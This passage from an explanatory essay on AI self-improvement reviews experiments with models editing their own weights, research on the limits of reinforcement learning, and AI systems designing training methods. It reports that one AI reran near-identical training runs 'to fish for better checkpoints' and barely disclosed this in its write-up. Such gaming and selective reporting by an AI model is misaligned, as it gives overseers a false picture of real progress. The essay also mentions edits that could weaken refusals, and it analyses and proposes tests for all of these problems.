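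The model was told only that some values in the copy were corrupt. The undamaged model did the reasoning, so the fault couldn't interfere with the search. It took all its measurements from the damaged copy and never read the original weights.

The model measured the copy's hidden states, which grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last. It first attributed the problem to the early layers, but several edits there failed. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix it examined by the median weight, ignoring signs. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for the others. To repair the copy, it capped the size of the weights in the damaged matrix at 15 times the median. It did the same in 19 matrices from the first eleven layers because it had inferred that the damage was widespread.

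Fan and colleagues tested the parts of this repair separately on 200 new problems:

| Version of the 27B model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5 |
| Damaged | 0.0 |
| Damaged, with the whole repair | 33.0 |
| Damaged, with only the change to the faulty matrix | 55.0 |
| Damaged, with only the changes to the other 19 matrices | 0.5 |

Changing the faulty matrix almost restored the copy, but the unnecessary changes then lowered its score by 22 points. The model didn't detect the drop because it compared the repaired copy only with the damaged one, which solved no problems. In its last test, the repair corrected 16 answers and spoiled none, so it looked like a complete success.

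The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on written mathematics. Average accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, which is 83 per cent of the undamaged model's accuracy. On ScreenSpot-v2, in which the model must click the right item on a screen, accuracy rose from 0 to 89 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the undamaged model.

This very small change helped with many subjects, as the proposed kind of change should, but its broad effect came from the nature of the fault. Every token passes through layer 30, and the damaged rows added eight huge numbers to its hidden state, so any change that removed those numbers would help with every subject.

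The model also didn't have to work out what the rows had originally contained. Its repair left random values in them, about ten times as large as the original weights, and the copy still worked. The clue to the damage was the size of the outliers. The last bits of the numbers held no trace like the one Aluguvelly discovered, because Fan and colleagues stored the damaged matrix in the model's normal 16-bit format.

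A fixed program might have done as well. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted the same kind of fault in vision models. A script that set unusually large rows to zero recovered between 94 and 100 per cent of the lost score. They note that this is a reason to make the comparison on the 27B model, not proof that a script could repair it.

### Why a planted fault is easier to repair

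The experiments of Li and colleagues also help explain why repairing a planted fault is easier than improving a healthy model. They gave an AI, Claude Opus 5.5, vision models with faults that can occur when someone moves a model between software systems. In one of these, the software has flipped small grids of weights in both directions. Write θ for the original weights, φ for the flip and θ′ = φ(θ) for the faulty weights. Flipping twice restores the original, so the edit that repairs the model is

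Δ = φ(θ′) − θ′

Once the AI knows which grids are flipped, it does not have to invent anything to repair the model. Across the experiments, it repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where it diagnosed the fault correctly, and in none of the 13 where it misdiagnosed it.

A correct diagnosis is much less useful with a healthy model, which has no φ to reverse. There may be no edit that helps, short of retraining most of the model. Fan and colleagues say they included the damaged copy for this reason. When an edit of a healthy model fails, we can't tell whether the AI missed the cause or the weights contained no cause that an edit could remove.

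A planted fault also stands out from its surroundings. The 27B model found the damaged matrix by comparing it with the others. The AI in the vision experiments needed something to compare against too. It could tell which layer was off in a model that stores the typical values of its hidden states, but in a model without these records, it missed faults that lowered the score by one to three points until Li and colleagues supplied the values. A weakness present throughout an undamaged model wouldn't stand out, because every layer would share it.

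Room for improvement also matters. The damaged copy of the 27B model had 58.5 points to regain and nothing to lose, so a repair that also did a lot of harm still gained 33 points. A healthy model has many correct answers to lose, and an edit that corrects 10 per cent of its answers but spoils another 10 per cent produces no gain.

Some planted faults are still hard to diagnose. When Li and colleagues shuffled the 256 inputs to a layer, the AI could find the layer but could not reliably recover the original order. When they planted two faults, the first could mask the second. This would also be a problem for self-improvement, since an AI might have to fix one limit before it could find the next.

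Other results from these experiments are more favourable to the proposal. The AI left all 21 healthy models alone. It repaired 33 of 48 faulty models, compared with 30 for a script that Li and colleagues wrote afterwards, when they knew the kinds of fault. On five kinds of fault that were new to both, the AI repaired all 15 models and the script only 4. An AI looking for its own weaknesses is in a similar position, because nobody can tell it in advance what kind of fault to expect.

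### What the smaller models did

The smaller Qwen models received the same task and tools as the 27B model, and none of them improved itself or repaired its damaged copy. The table compares the sessions with a limit of 16,384 tokens:

| Model | Code runs that failed (%) | Paired tests | Result of editing itself | Damaged copy after repair (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90 | 0 | No edit | 0 |
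| 4B | 12 | 17 | Withdrew its edits | 0 |
| 9B | 37 | 18 | Fell from 47.5 to 0% | 0 |
| 27B | 25 | 5 | Withdrew its edit | 33 |

The 2B model described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and never tried to change any. The 4B model made random changes to some of its weights. In each of its 17 tests, the unedited version solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding changes until it had altered 240 sets of weights, then undid them all at the end.

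The 9B model also tried random changes, but tested them only on problems it already got wrong, which couldn't show whether an edit did harm. It then submitted an edit that made it write garbled text up to the token limit on every problem. When it tried to repair the damage, its code printed the spread of the weights in each matrix. The spread in the damaged matrix was about eight times as large as in any other, but the model didn't mention this.

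Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which comes from one family of models. Each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and with the same token limit, the 27B model didn't improve itself either. Its successful edits came from extra sessions with the shorter limit, which the smaller models never had. The repair is a fairer comparison because each size had one attempt on the same terms, and there only the 27B model succeeded.

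The models differed more clearly in behaviour than in results. The 27B model took measurements before making a change, tested the change on suitable problems, and dropped it if it failed. These are ordinary research skills, and stronger AIs have more of them. Much stronger models may therefore be much better at editing their own weights, although better experiments can't help if a healthy model has no simple fault to find.

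The 27B model learned about its hidden states by running code on a copy, as an outside researcher would. Fan and colleagues didn't have a different model of similar ability edit the 27B model with the same tools. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that a model has any advantage in editing its own weights.

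## Testing whether an improvement is new and general

If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a change that raises this to nine out of ten is useful, but the model already had some way of solving the problem. An AI that had changed the part limiting its reasoning should also solve problems it couldn't solve at all before, in subjects it hadn't practised. A score based on one attempt per problem in one subject can't show whether the AI can solve such problems or whether its improvement extends to other subjects.

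### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

To separate new ability from better use of old ability, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Suppose a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are right. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the answers, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only wrong ones, so

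pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With one right answer in ten, this gives 10 per cent at k = 1. At k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible choices miss the right answer, so pass@5 is 50 per cent. Treating 0.1 as the success rate and calculating 1 − 0.9⁵ gives 41 per cent, and estimates made that way are too low on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems, and training raises that chance to 60 per cent on half of them and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 then rises from 10 to 30 per cent, while pass@64 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

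In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems involving mathematics, programming and images. The trained versions solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

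Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions widened that range. The reinforcement learning result fits the steering experiments of Venhoff and colleagues, which suggested that a model mainly learns when to use operations it already has.

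### The replies, and where the dispute stands

One reply is that base models get some answers right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and proposes a stricter measure that counts a correct answer only if another model accepts the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this. They read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it got right less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Their results were similar in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. Luck probably explains part of the base models' advantage at large k, but not all of it.

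The result also depends on which model counts as the starting point. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used a number game in which a program can list every solution. For example, the player has to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. They followed a 3-billion-weight model through 275 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Stage of training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts (%) |
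|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| Step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| Step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

The final model failed on many problems that it had solved at step 50, but it solved some that the untrained model had not. Less than 3 per cent of the untrained model's answers were in a valid format, so much of the early gain may have come from learning to format answers correctly.

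Zhou and Li also traced the later loss to the model's first moves. The model had mostly stopped trying some of them, although it could still finish from them. When they supplied an opening such as "4 ×", the final model completed a solution with that opening 21.2 per cent of the time, up from 1.8 per cent. They recovered some of the variety without further training by blending the weights of layers 20 to 28 with those from step 50. This raised the share of solutions found by 37 per cent, with no loss in pass@1.

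Other researchers have looked for problems that a model can solve only after reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their small models had learned. The models first practised problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. But when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not have this benefit.

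In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the strongest evidence of new ability. They taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then used reinforcement learning with a token limit too low to solve the harder circuits gate by gate. At four levels of difficulty beyond the limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits out of 40 within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of these, even in 1,024 attempts. The trained model had learned valid shortcuts that combine several steps, and it correctly used one that training had never required.

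However, these circuits were hard because of the token limit. The starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose gate-by-gate solutions fitted within the limit. Although the shortcuts were new to the model, it might have solved many of the other circuits without them if it had been allowed more tokens.

Studies also disagree about when models learn to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models learn new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), this worked only if earlier training had included some two-part problems, after which reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found much the same. A model that had seen only one-step programs learned almost nothing about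 two-step ones from reinforcement learning. A model that had seen some two-step examples improved by 2.1 points at k = 64, but the advantage was gone by k = 512. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for settling disputes about whether training gives a model new abilities. It has 181 high-school competition problems, each of which at least one small model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. If a model failed a problem before training and solves it afterwards, that counts as an expansion of its abilities. The reinforcement-trained models tested in the paper did poorly, including one whose developers had reported that longer training lets models solve new problems.

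Even 1,024 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 36 per cent chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and then a 64 per cent chance of solving the problem in the next 1,024 attempts. An unchanged model could therefore appear to have gained an ability if it took the test again.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, dealt with this by counting in both directions. Yang compared 20 reinforcement-trained models with the reasoning models they started from, and split each gain into parts. If f is the share of answers a model finishes and r is the share of finished answers that are right, the score is f × r. With 0 for the original model and 1 for the trained one, the change in score is

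f₁r₁ − f₀r₀ = (f₁ − f₀)r₁ + f₀(r₁ − r₀)

The first term is the gain from finishing, and the second is the gain from reliability. Yang then separates a third part, reach, which covers problems that the original model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. Reach is the trained model's score on these problems minus the original model's score on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

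At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change. Yang selected problems on which the trained models did better at the lower limit, then gave the original models 64,000 tokens to solve them. The original models' score rose from 44 to 80 per cent, above the trained models' 68. Where the original models already had enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and found only five that involved real physics the original couldn't do.

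The first formula also works for the 27B model's best edit of itself. The edit raised the share of answers that the model finished from 66.4 to 73.9 per cent, and its reliability, the share of finished answers that were right, from 86.1 to 86.3 per cent. Finishing more answers added 0.075 × 86.3 = 6.5 points to overall accuracy, and higher reliability added 0.1. Because the extra finished answers may be to harder problems, Yang also compares reliability on only the problems that both versions finish.

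By late 2026, the evidence on reinforcement learning is less contradictory than the papers' titles suggest. On standard mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly helps models finish and makes them more reliable. It can produce new methods when a task lies slightly beyond what the model already does and the model has the necessary component skills. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar view. An edit that only releases existing ability therefore resembles most of what reinforcement learning does on standard mathematics. It could still be worth making, but each such gain leaves less existing ability to release.

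### Whether training in mathematics helps elsewhere

A gain can be new and still be narrow. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other subjects. The models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions. Each row below averages four benchmarks:

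| Average score (%) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation did about equally well in mathematics, but imitation badly damaged the model's ability to answer questions about a conversation or follow instructions. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's hidden states and choice of words much less than imitation did. That makes sense, because reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it wrote itself, while imitation trains it to copy another model's writing.

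The gain in other reasoning is less broad than it appears from the averages, because most of it came from a planning benchmark. The base model scored only 10.7 per cent on that benchmark, perhaps because it often failed to answer in the required form. Imitation hardly helped outside mathematics and planning, but reinforcement learning did. The average score on the other three benchmarks (science, programming and medicine) was 36.6 per cent before training, 37.5 after imitation and 46.2 after reinforcement learning.

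Yang's results from 2026 support the second finding. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and almost none had more than a trace of physics in their reinforcement learning. In all 16 cases where the original model had enough tokens to finish, the trained model was more reliable in physics, by about 3 points on average. Physics uses a lot of mathematics, so this is transfer to a neighbouring subject.

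A model also seems to need some earlier training on a new subject before its reasoning skills transfer there. Zhang, Neubig and Yue gave their small models the same arithmetic in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. When the second setting made up none of the original training text, or only 0.1 per cent, reinforcement learning on both settings didn't help the model in the second. When it made up 1 per cent, even with only the simplest problems, the model learned to solve the hardest ones. A general improvement to reasoning may therefore look narrow if it is tested on a subject that was almost absent from the model's training text.

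### Whether a gain lies on the general factor

Psychologists have been asking a similar question about people for decades. Most people do better the second time they take an intelligence test, but few psychologists think they have become more intelligent in a week. To separate the two, add a constant for each test to the factor model:

score on test j = τ_j + ℓ_j · g + error

Here τ_j is the score expected of someone with average general ability and ℓ_j is the test's loading. If a person's g rises by 0.5, their scores on tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 should rise by 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. Gains proportional to the loadings suggest a change in g. Gains unrelated to the loadings, or larger where the loadings are small, suggest that people have learned something about the particular tests.

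Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests: No g*, applied this comparison to 64 studies in which a total of 26,990 people took the same tests twice. After they corrected for statistical error, the correlation between gains and loadings was −1.00. They also looked at a South African programme that taught people to solve Raven's matrices. The questions on which scores improved most tended to have low loadings, and the training lowered loadings overall.

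Because a correlation depends only on how gains vary from test to test, this comparison could miss a small rise in g beneath larger gains from familiarity. A stricter approach is to check whether a test still measures the same thing after training. If only g has changed, τ and ℓ should be the same before and after, and two people with equal g should have the same expected score whether or not they had the training. This doesn't hold for someone who has memorised the answers to a vocabulary test, because their score on that test is too high for their general ability.

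Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) used a related method in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* They studied 1,091 people in Scotland who took an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. People with more schooling did better on the later tests than their scores at 11 would predict. A model in which schooling improved particular skills fitted the data better than one in which it raised g. Those skills are valuable, and they lasted for decades.

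The closest human counterpart to changing one limiting part is training working memory, which Sotala suggested an AI might improve in itself. Au and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of one popular exercise and found a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation on reasoning tests. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons covering many kinds of working-memory training. The training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but it did not convincingly improve reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some other activity. Some of the gain Au and colleagues found may have come from expectations and effort.

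These studies show how easily a gain on a favorably chosen test can be mistaken for a general one. They don't prove that an AI's general ability is equally hard to raise, because nobody in them could edit a brain.

The comparison of gains with loadings is harder to use on language models. Krakauer's five benchmarks had nearly equal loadings, so a rise in the general factor would raise all five scores by almost the same number of standard deviations. Any correlation between gains and loadings would be mostly noise. An experimenter would need to add tests with low loadings, such as the picture puzzles of Haznitrama and colleagues, which barely correlated with standard benchmarks.

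Looping could also produce a misleading match between gains and loadings. If long, difficult tests have the highest loadings and also make a model loop most often, an edit that stops the loops will produce the largest gains on those tests. Conversely, an edit could help with every task without its gains following the loadings, because the factor reflects only differences between existing models. Comparing gains with the loadings can add to the evidence, but a large gain on unrelated tasks matters more.

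### Designing a decisive test

If an AI submits an edit that raises its score in mathematics, the edit may or may not have improved its reasoning in general. To find out, someone else should then choose other subjects to test, such as contract law, medical diagnosis, route planning and programming. The AI can't have tuned its edit to subjects chosen after it submitted the edit. The problems should also be new, because a model may answer familiar ones from memory. Ilić and Gignac also point to a definition of machine intelligence as the capacity to complete novel tasks.

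The unedited model should finish at least 95 per cent of its answers in each subject, so that there is little to gain from stopping loops. Takehi and colleagues used a weaker version of this control when they tried the same task on Gemma. The model should also get between about 20 and 80 per cent of the problems right, so that its score has room to rise or fall.

The edited model then has to beat several alternatives:

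| Alternative | What to conclude if it does as well as the edit |
|---|---|
| The unedited model with a much higher token limit | The edit saves tokens |
| The unedited model with the best settings and prompt | Nobody needed to change the weights |
| The best of many random edits | The AI's diagnosis contributed nothing |
| Ordinary fine-tuning at the same cost | The edit works, but training is as good |

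Each alternative to the edit should be chosen through an equally extensive search. An AI that tries many edits and keeps the best will appear to make progress even if none of them works. For example, if it tries 28 useless edits and measures each with a standard error of 1.2 points, the best will look like a gain of about 2.4 points. Its best edit should therefore be compared with the best of 28 random edits, chosen on the same practice problems. Each random edit should change the same layers as the AI's edit, and have the same form and the same sum of squared weight changes.

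Settings and prompts need as much care, because very small changes can matter. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose score on 120 hard competition problems had risen from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent through reinforcement learning. They tried to get the same gain from the base model in cheaper ways:

| Version | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
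| First word forced to be "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Trained model's choice used wherever the two models' preferred tokens differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and making the base model start with the same word recovered about a third of the gain. Using the trained model's choices for about 4 per cent of tokens recovered most of it. Another method, power sampling, favours whole answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. It helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on these harder ones. An experimenter who compared an edit only with the base model's default prompt might credit the edit with gains that the base model could partly achieve by starting with a different word.

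A comparison with fine-tuning should count everything the editing AI used, including its reasoning and failed trials. Tire and colleagues set a useful precedent by comparing their add-on with ordinary training on the same data.

To test whether the edit added new ability, the experimenter can collect several hundred answers to each problem from both the edited and unedited models and compare pass@k as k grows. If the edited model leads at k = 1 but not at k = 256, it is probably only more reliable. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest counting the problems a changed model has gained, lost and kept, which is more informative than the net change. A second set of answers from the unedited model shows how many problems appear to be gained by chance. Someone should then read the solutions to the problems that only the edited model solved.

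Automatic grading also needs checking. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list seven common errors. For example, a grader may reject "C" because the answer key has "C)1000", or mark 5, 3, 4 wrong because the key has 3, 4, 5. An edit that only changed how a model writes its answers could raise the model's score on a test with such grading errors.

The whole procedure has to be repeated, including the AI's search for an edit. The 27B model gained 6.6 points in its best session but averaged 1.4 over all eight, counting a gain of zero for each session in which it withdrew its edits. Keeping only the best edit from several sessions is reasonable if its gain is then measured on new problems. Repeating the test on different models would show whether an AI can find such edits reliably or succeeded once because the model had an unusual fault.

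The number of problems also limits how small a gain the test can reliably detect. The held-out test of the 27B model used 490 problems with eight answers each, and the gain from its best edit had a standard error of about 0.8 points. A test of that size would detect a true gain of 2 points about 70 per cent of the time. If an edit does nothing, there is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten subjects will show a significant difference. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance to judge the edit by the average gain and the number of subjects that improve.

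Finally, the edit must not damage the model's other abilities. The experimenter should test its knowledge, use of other languages, handling of long documents and ability to follow instructions, including on tasks it did well before the edit. Mathematics scores, for example, did not show how much ability Huan and colleagues' imitation-trained model had lost elsewhere.

Safety training needs separate tests because ordinary benchmarks don't measure it. An edit meant to make a model less hesitant could accidentally weaken its refusals of dangerous requests if the edit's direction overlaps with the one Heretic removes. The experimenter should test the original and edited models on the same dangerous requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and conversations in which users confidently insist on something false. If the edit shortens the model's written reasoning, the experimenter should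 also check whether people can still spot bad behaviour by reading it.

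## Changing the training process, and whether gains build on one another

An edit has to beat alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning, which is a small example of a rival to finding and changing the parts responsible for reasoning. On this view, no particular part of a finished model is responsible for its general ability, which comes from the computing power, data, architecture and training method that produced it. Getting a better AI would mean changing those inputs and training a successor.

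### What a better training run can improve

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that one formula predicted the loss well:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss on new text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other five are constants, which they estimated as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For their own model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives

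L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Better training can't reduce it. Switching to more predictable text would lower E without making the model more capable.

A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of weights. Doubling N shrinks it by 21 per cent. A better architecture lowers A instead, so one that cuts A by 21 per cent reduces the loss as much as doubling the size of the model. B/D^β is the loss added by having limited data. Doubling D shrinks it by 18 per cent, and cleaner data or a better training method can do the same by lowering B.

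More weights and data bring diminishing returns. Halving A/N^α takes 7.7 times as many weights, and halving B/D^β takes 12 times as much data. Since training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, halving both terms would take about 90 times as much computation. A higher α or β would help increasingly as models grew, but Joel Hestness and others at Baidu found in 2017 that better architectures mostly lowered the whole curve without changing its exponent.

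The 2022 constants have largely been superseded. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and others recovered the data from one of the original plots, fitted the formula again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these constants, limited data added only 0.075 to Chinchilla's loss, less than half the original estimate, and about seven times as much data would halve that amount. Both sets of constants apply only to the kind of model and text that Hoffmann and others used.

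The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, and L measures only how well a model predicts existing text. The looping that caused Qwen3.5-0.8B to lose most of its mathematics score would hardly affect L.

Training has a clear advantage over editing because nobody has to find the weights that matter. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that better training algorithms are also the improvements most likely to build on one another. Faster software eventually reaches the limits of the chips it runs on, and the supply of human text is finite, but a better algorithm improves every later training run, including the one that produces the next AI researcher. An edit to one model's weights is lost when a successor is trained from scratch, because the successor starts with new random weights.

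Edits take much less computing to try, however, because testing a new training method means training a model. Fan and colleagues report that each of the 27B model's best sessions took a few hours on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI.

### How well AI designs training methods

Chi and colleagues tested whether AI agents could improve algorithms written by human researchers. They collected ten research programs, eight that train models and two that average or shrink models already trained. An agent had four hours on one GPU to rewrite a program. The team then ran the new version from the beginning for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a test that the agent had not been able to run.

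A score of 0.1 means that the rewritten program did as well as the original, and a score of 1 means a perfect result. For most of the tasks, a program that beat the original scored

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (new − original) / (perfect − original)

For example, raising a model's accuracy from 40 to 70 per cent closes half the gap to 100 and scores 0.55. Six AI systems, most of them at several reasoning settings, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the system did worse than the original program or produced no usable model.

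The scale makes these results look somewhat worse than they are, because small models can't get perfect results even with the best training. But the gains were also small on the tasks closest to improving a reasoning model. In one, a model with 1.5 billion weights learns programming from example answers, and the best attempt raised its score from 12.7 to 13.8 per cent. In another, a small model learns competition mathematics with guidance from another model, and the best attempt raised the small model's score from 43.6 to 44.9 per cent.

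The most impressive gain was on a puzzle game. The original program used reinforcement learning, and its model solved 17 per cent of new puzzles. Several agents instead generated large numbers of puzzles, computed the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves. It then solved all the new puzzles. This method requires a way to compute the right answer, so it would not work for a subject such as contract law.

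Chi and colleagues also examined what the agents had changed. Of 263 rewritten programs, 141 changed only how the training run went, such as its length or step size. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by using a different loss, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Raising the agents' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share that changed how the model learns from 8 to 64 per cent. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference in scores. Still, Chi and colleagues think a good researcher works out which mechanism is failing before changing it, and that few agents did this. Improving a training method therefore also seems to require diagnosis, but of a training run rather than a finished model's weights.

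*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which an AI had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had never seen. The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a program the model wrote crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the fact that it failed. This method also uses the error message, which contains much more information about what went wrong.

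GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 2 per cent, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models also reran almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. An AI that did this while improving itself could build every later round on a gain that never existed. Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, did better but still didn't match it, so coming up with a good idea and carrying it out were both difficult.

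AI contributes more when it works with people. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees to estimate the effect. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the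 Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic could be speeding up this much even if its models are as poor at inventing methods as those that Epoch AI tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), agents write code and run experiments, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* summarises OpenAI data that show a similar division of work. Agents rarely did high-level planning. Of the completed tasks that would take a person four to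 eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

### Models that write their own training data

A model can also contribute to its own training without inventing a new method. In the best-known example, SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues (2025) had a model write "self-edits". In one experiment, the model reads a passage and writes notes on its implications. After training on the notes, it answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The notes that lead to the best answers become examples for training the model to write better notes.

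The model had 7 billion weights and answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly without any training on the passages. Training on the passages raised this only to 33.5 per cent. Training on the model's own notes as well raised it to 39.7 per cent, and to 47.0 per cent after two rounds of learning to write better notes. Using notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

The model got better at preparing material for its own learning, which could help in many subjects. If abilities help one another grow, as in mutualism, this might be a good one to improve. But Zweiger and colleagues also found that when the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, so its gains didn't simply add up.

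### Proving that a change helps, or testing it

A system that changes itself repeatedly needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The strictest such rule belongs to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first described in 2003. This is a program that contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware and its environment, along with a utility function that defines success. It searches for proofs about itself. It may rewrite any of its code, including the code for finding proofs, but only after proving that

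expected utility if it makes the change now > expected utility if it keeps searching

The proof has to show that the change is worth making now, even though the program might find a better one if it kept searching. Schmidhuber concluded that such a machine can't get stuck with a change that is only better than similar changes, provided the machine's description of the world is correct.

Nobody has made a practical version for a system like a language model. The machine would need a mathematical definition of a good answer in contract law, and a proof about how a model with billions of weights would respond to questions nobody has asked yet. Some useful changes might also be impossible to prove useful, because of the limits Kurt Gödel discovered on what formal systems can prove. Working systems therefore test their changes instead, as *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth,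 Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and others introduced in 2025, starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its failures and rewrites its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it still works, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a change that doesn't help immediately may lead to one that does. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

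The language model's weights stayed the same. The agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to compare several attempts at a problem. Such changes get more out of the model's existing ability, as a better prompt does.

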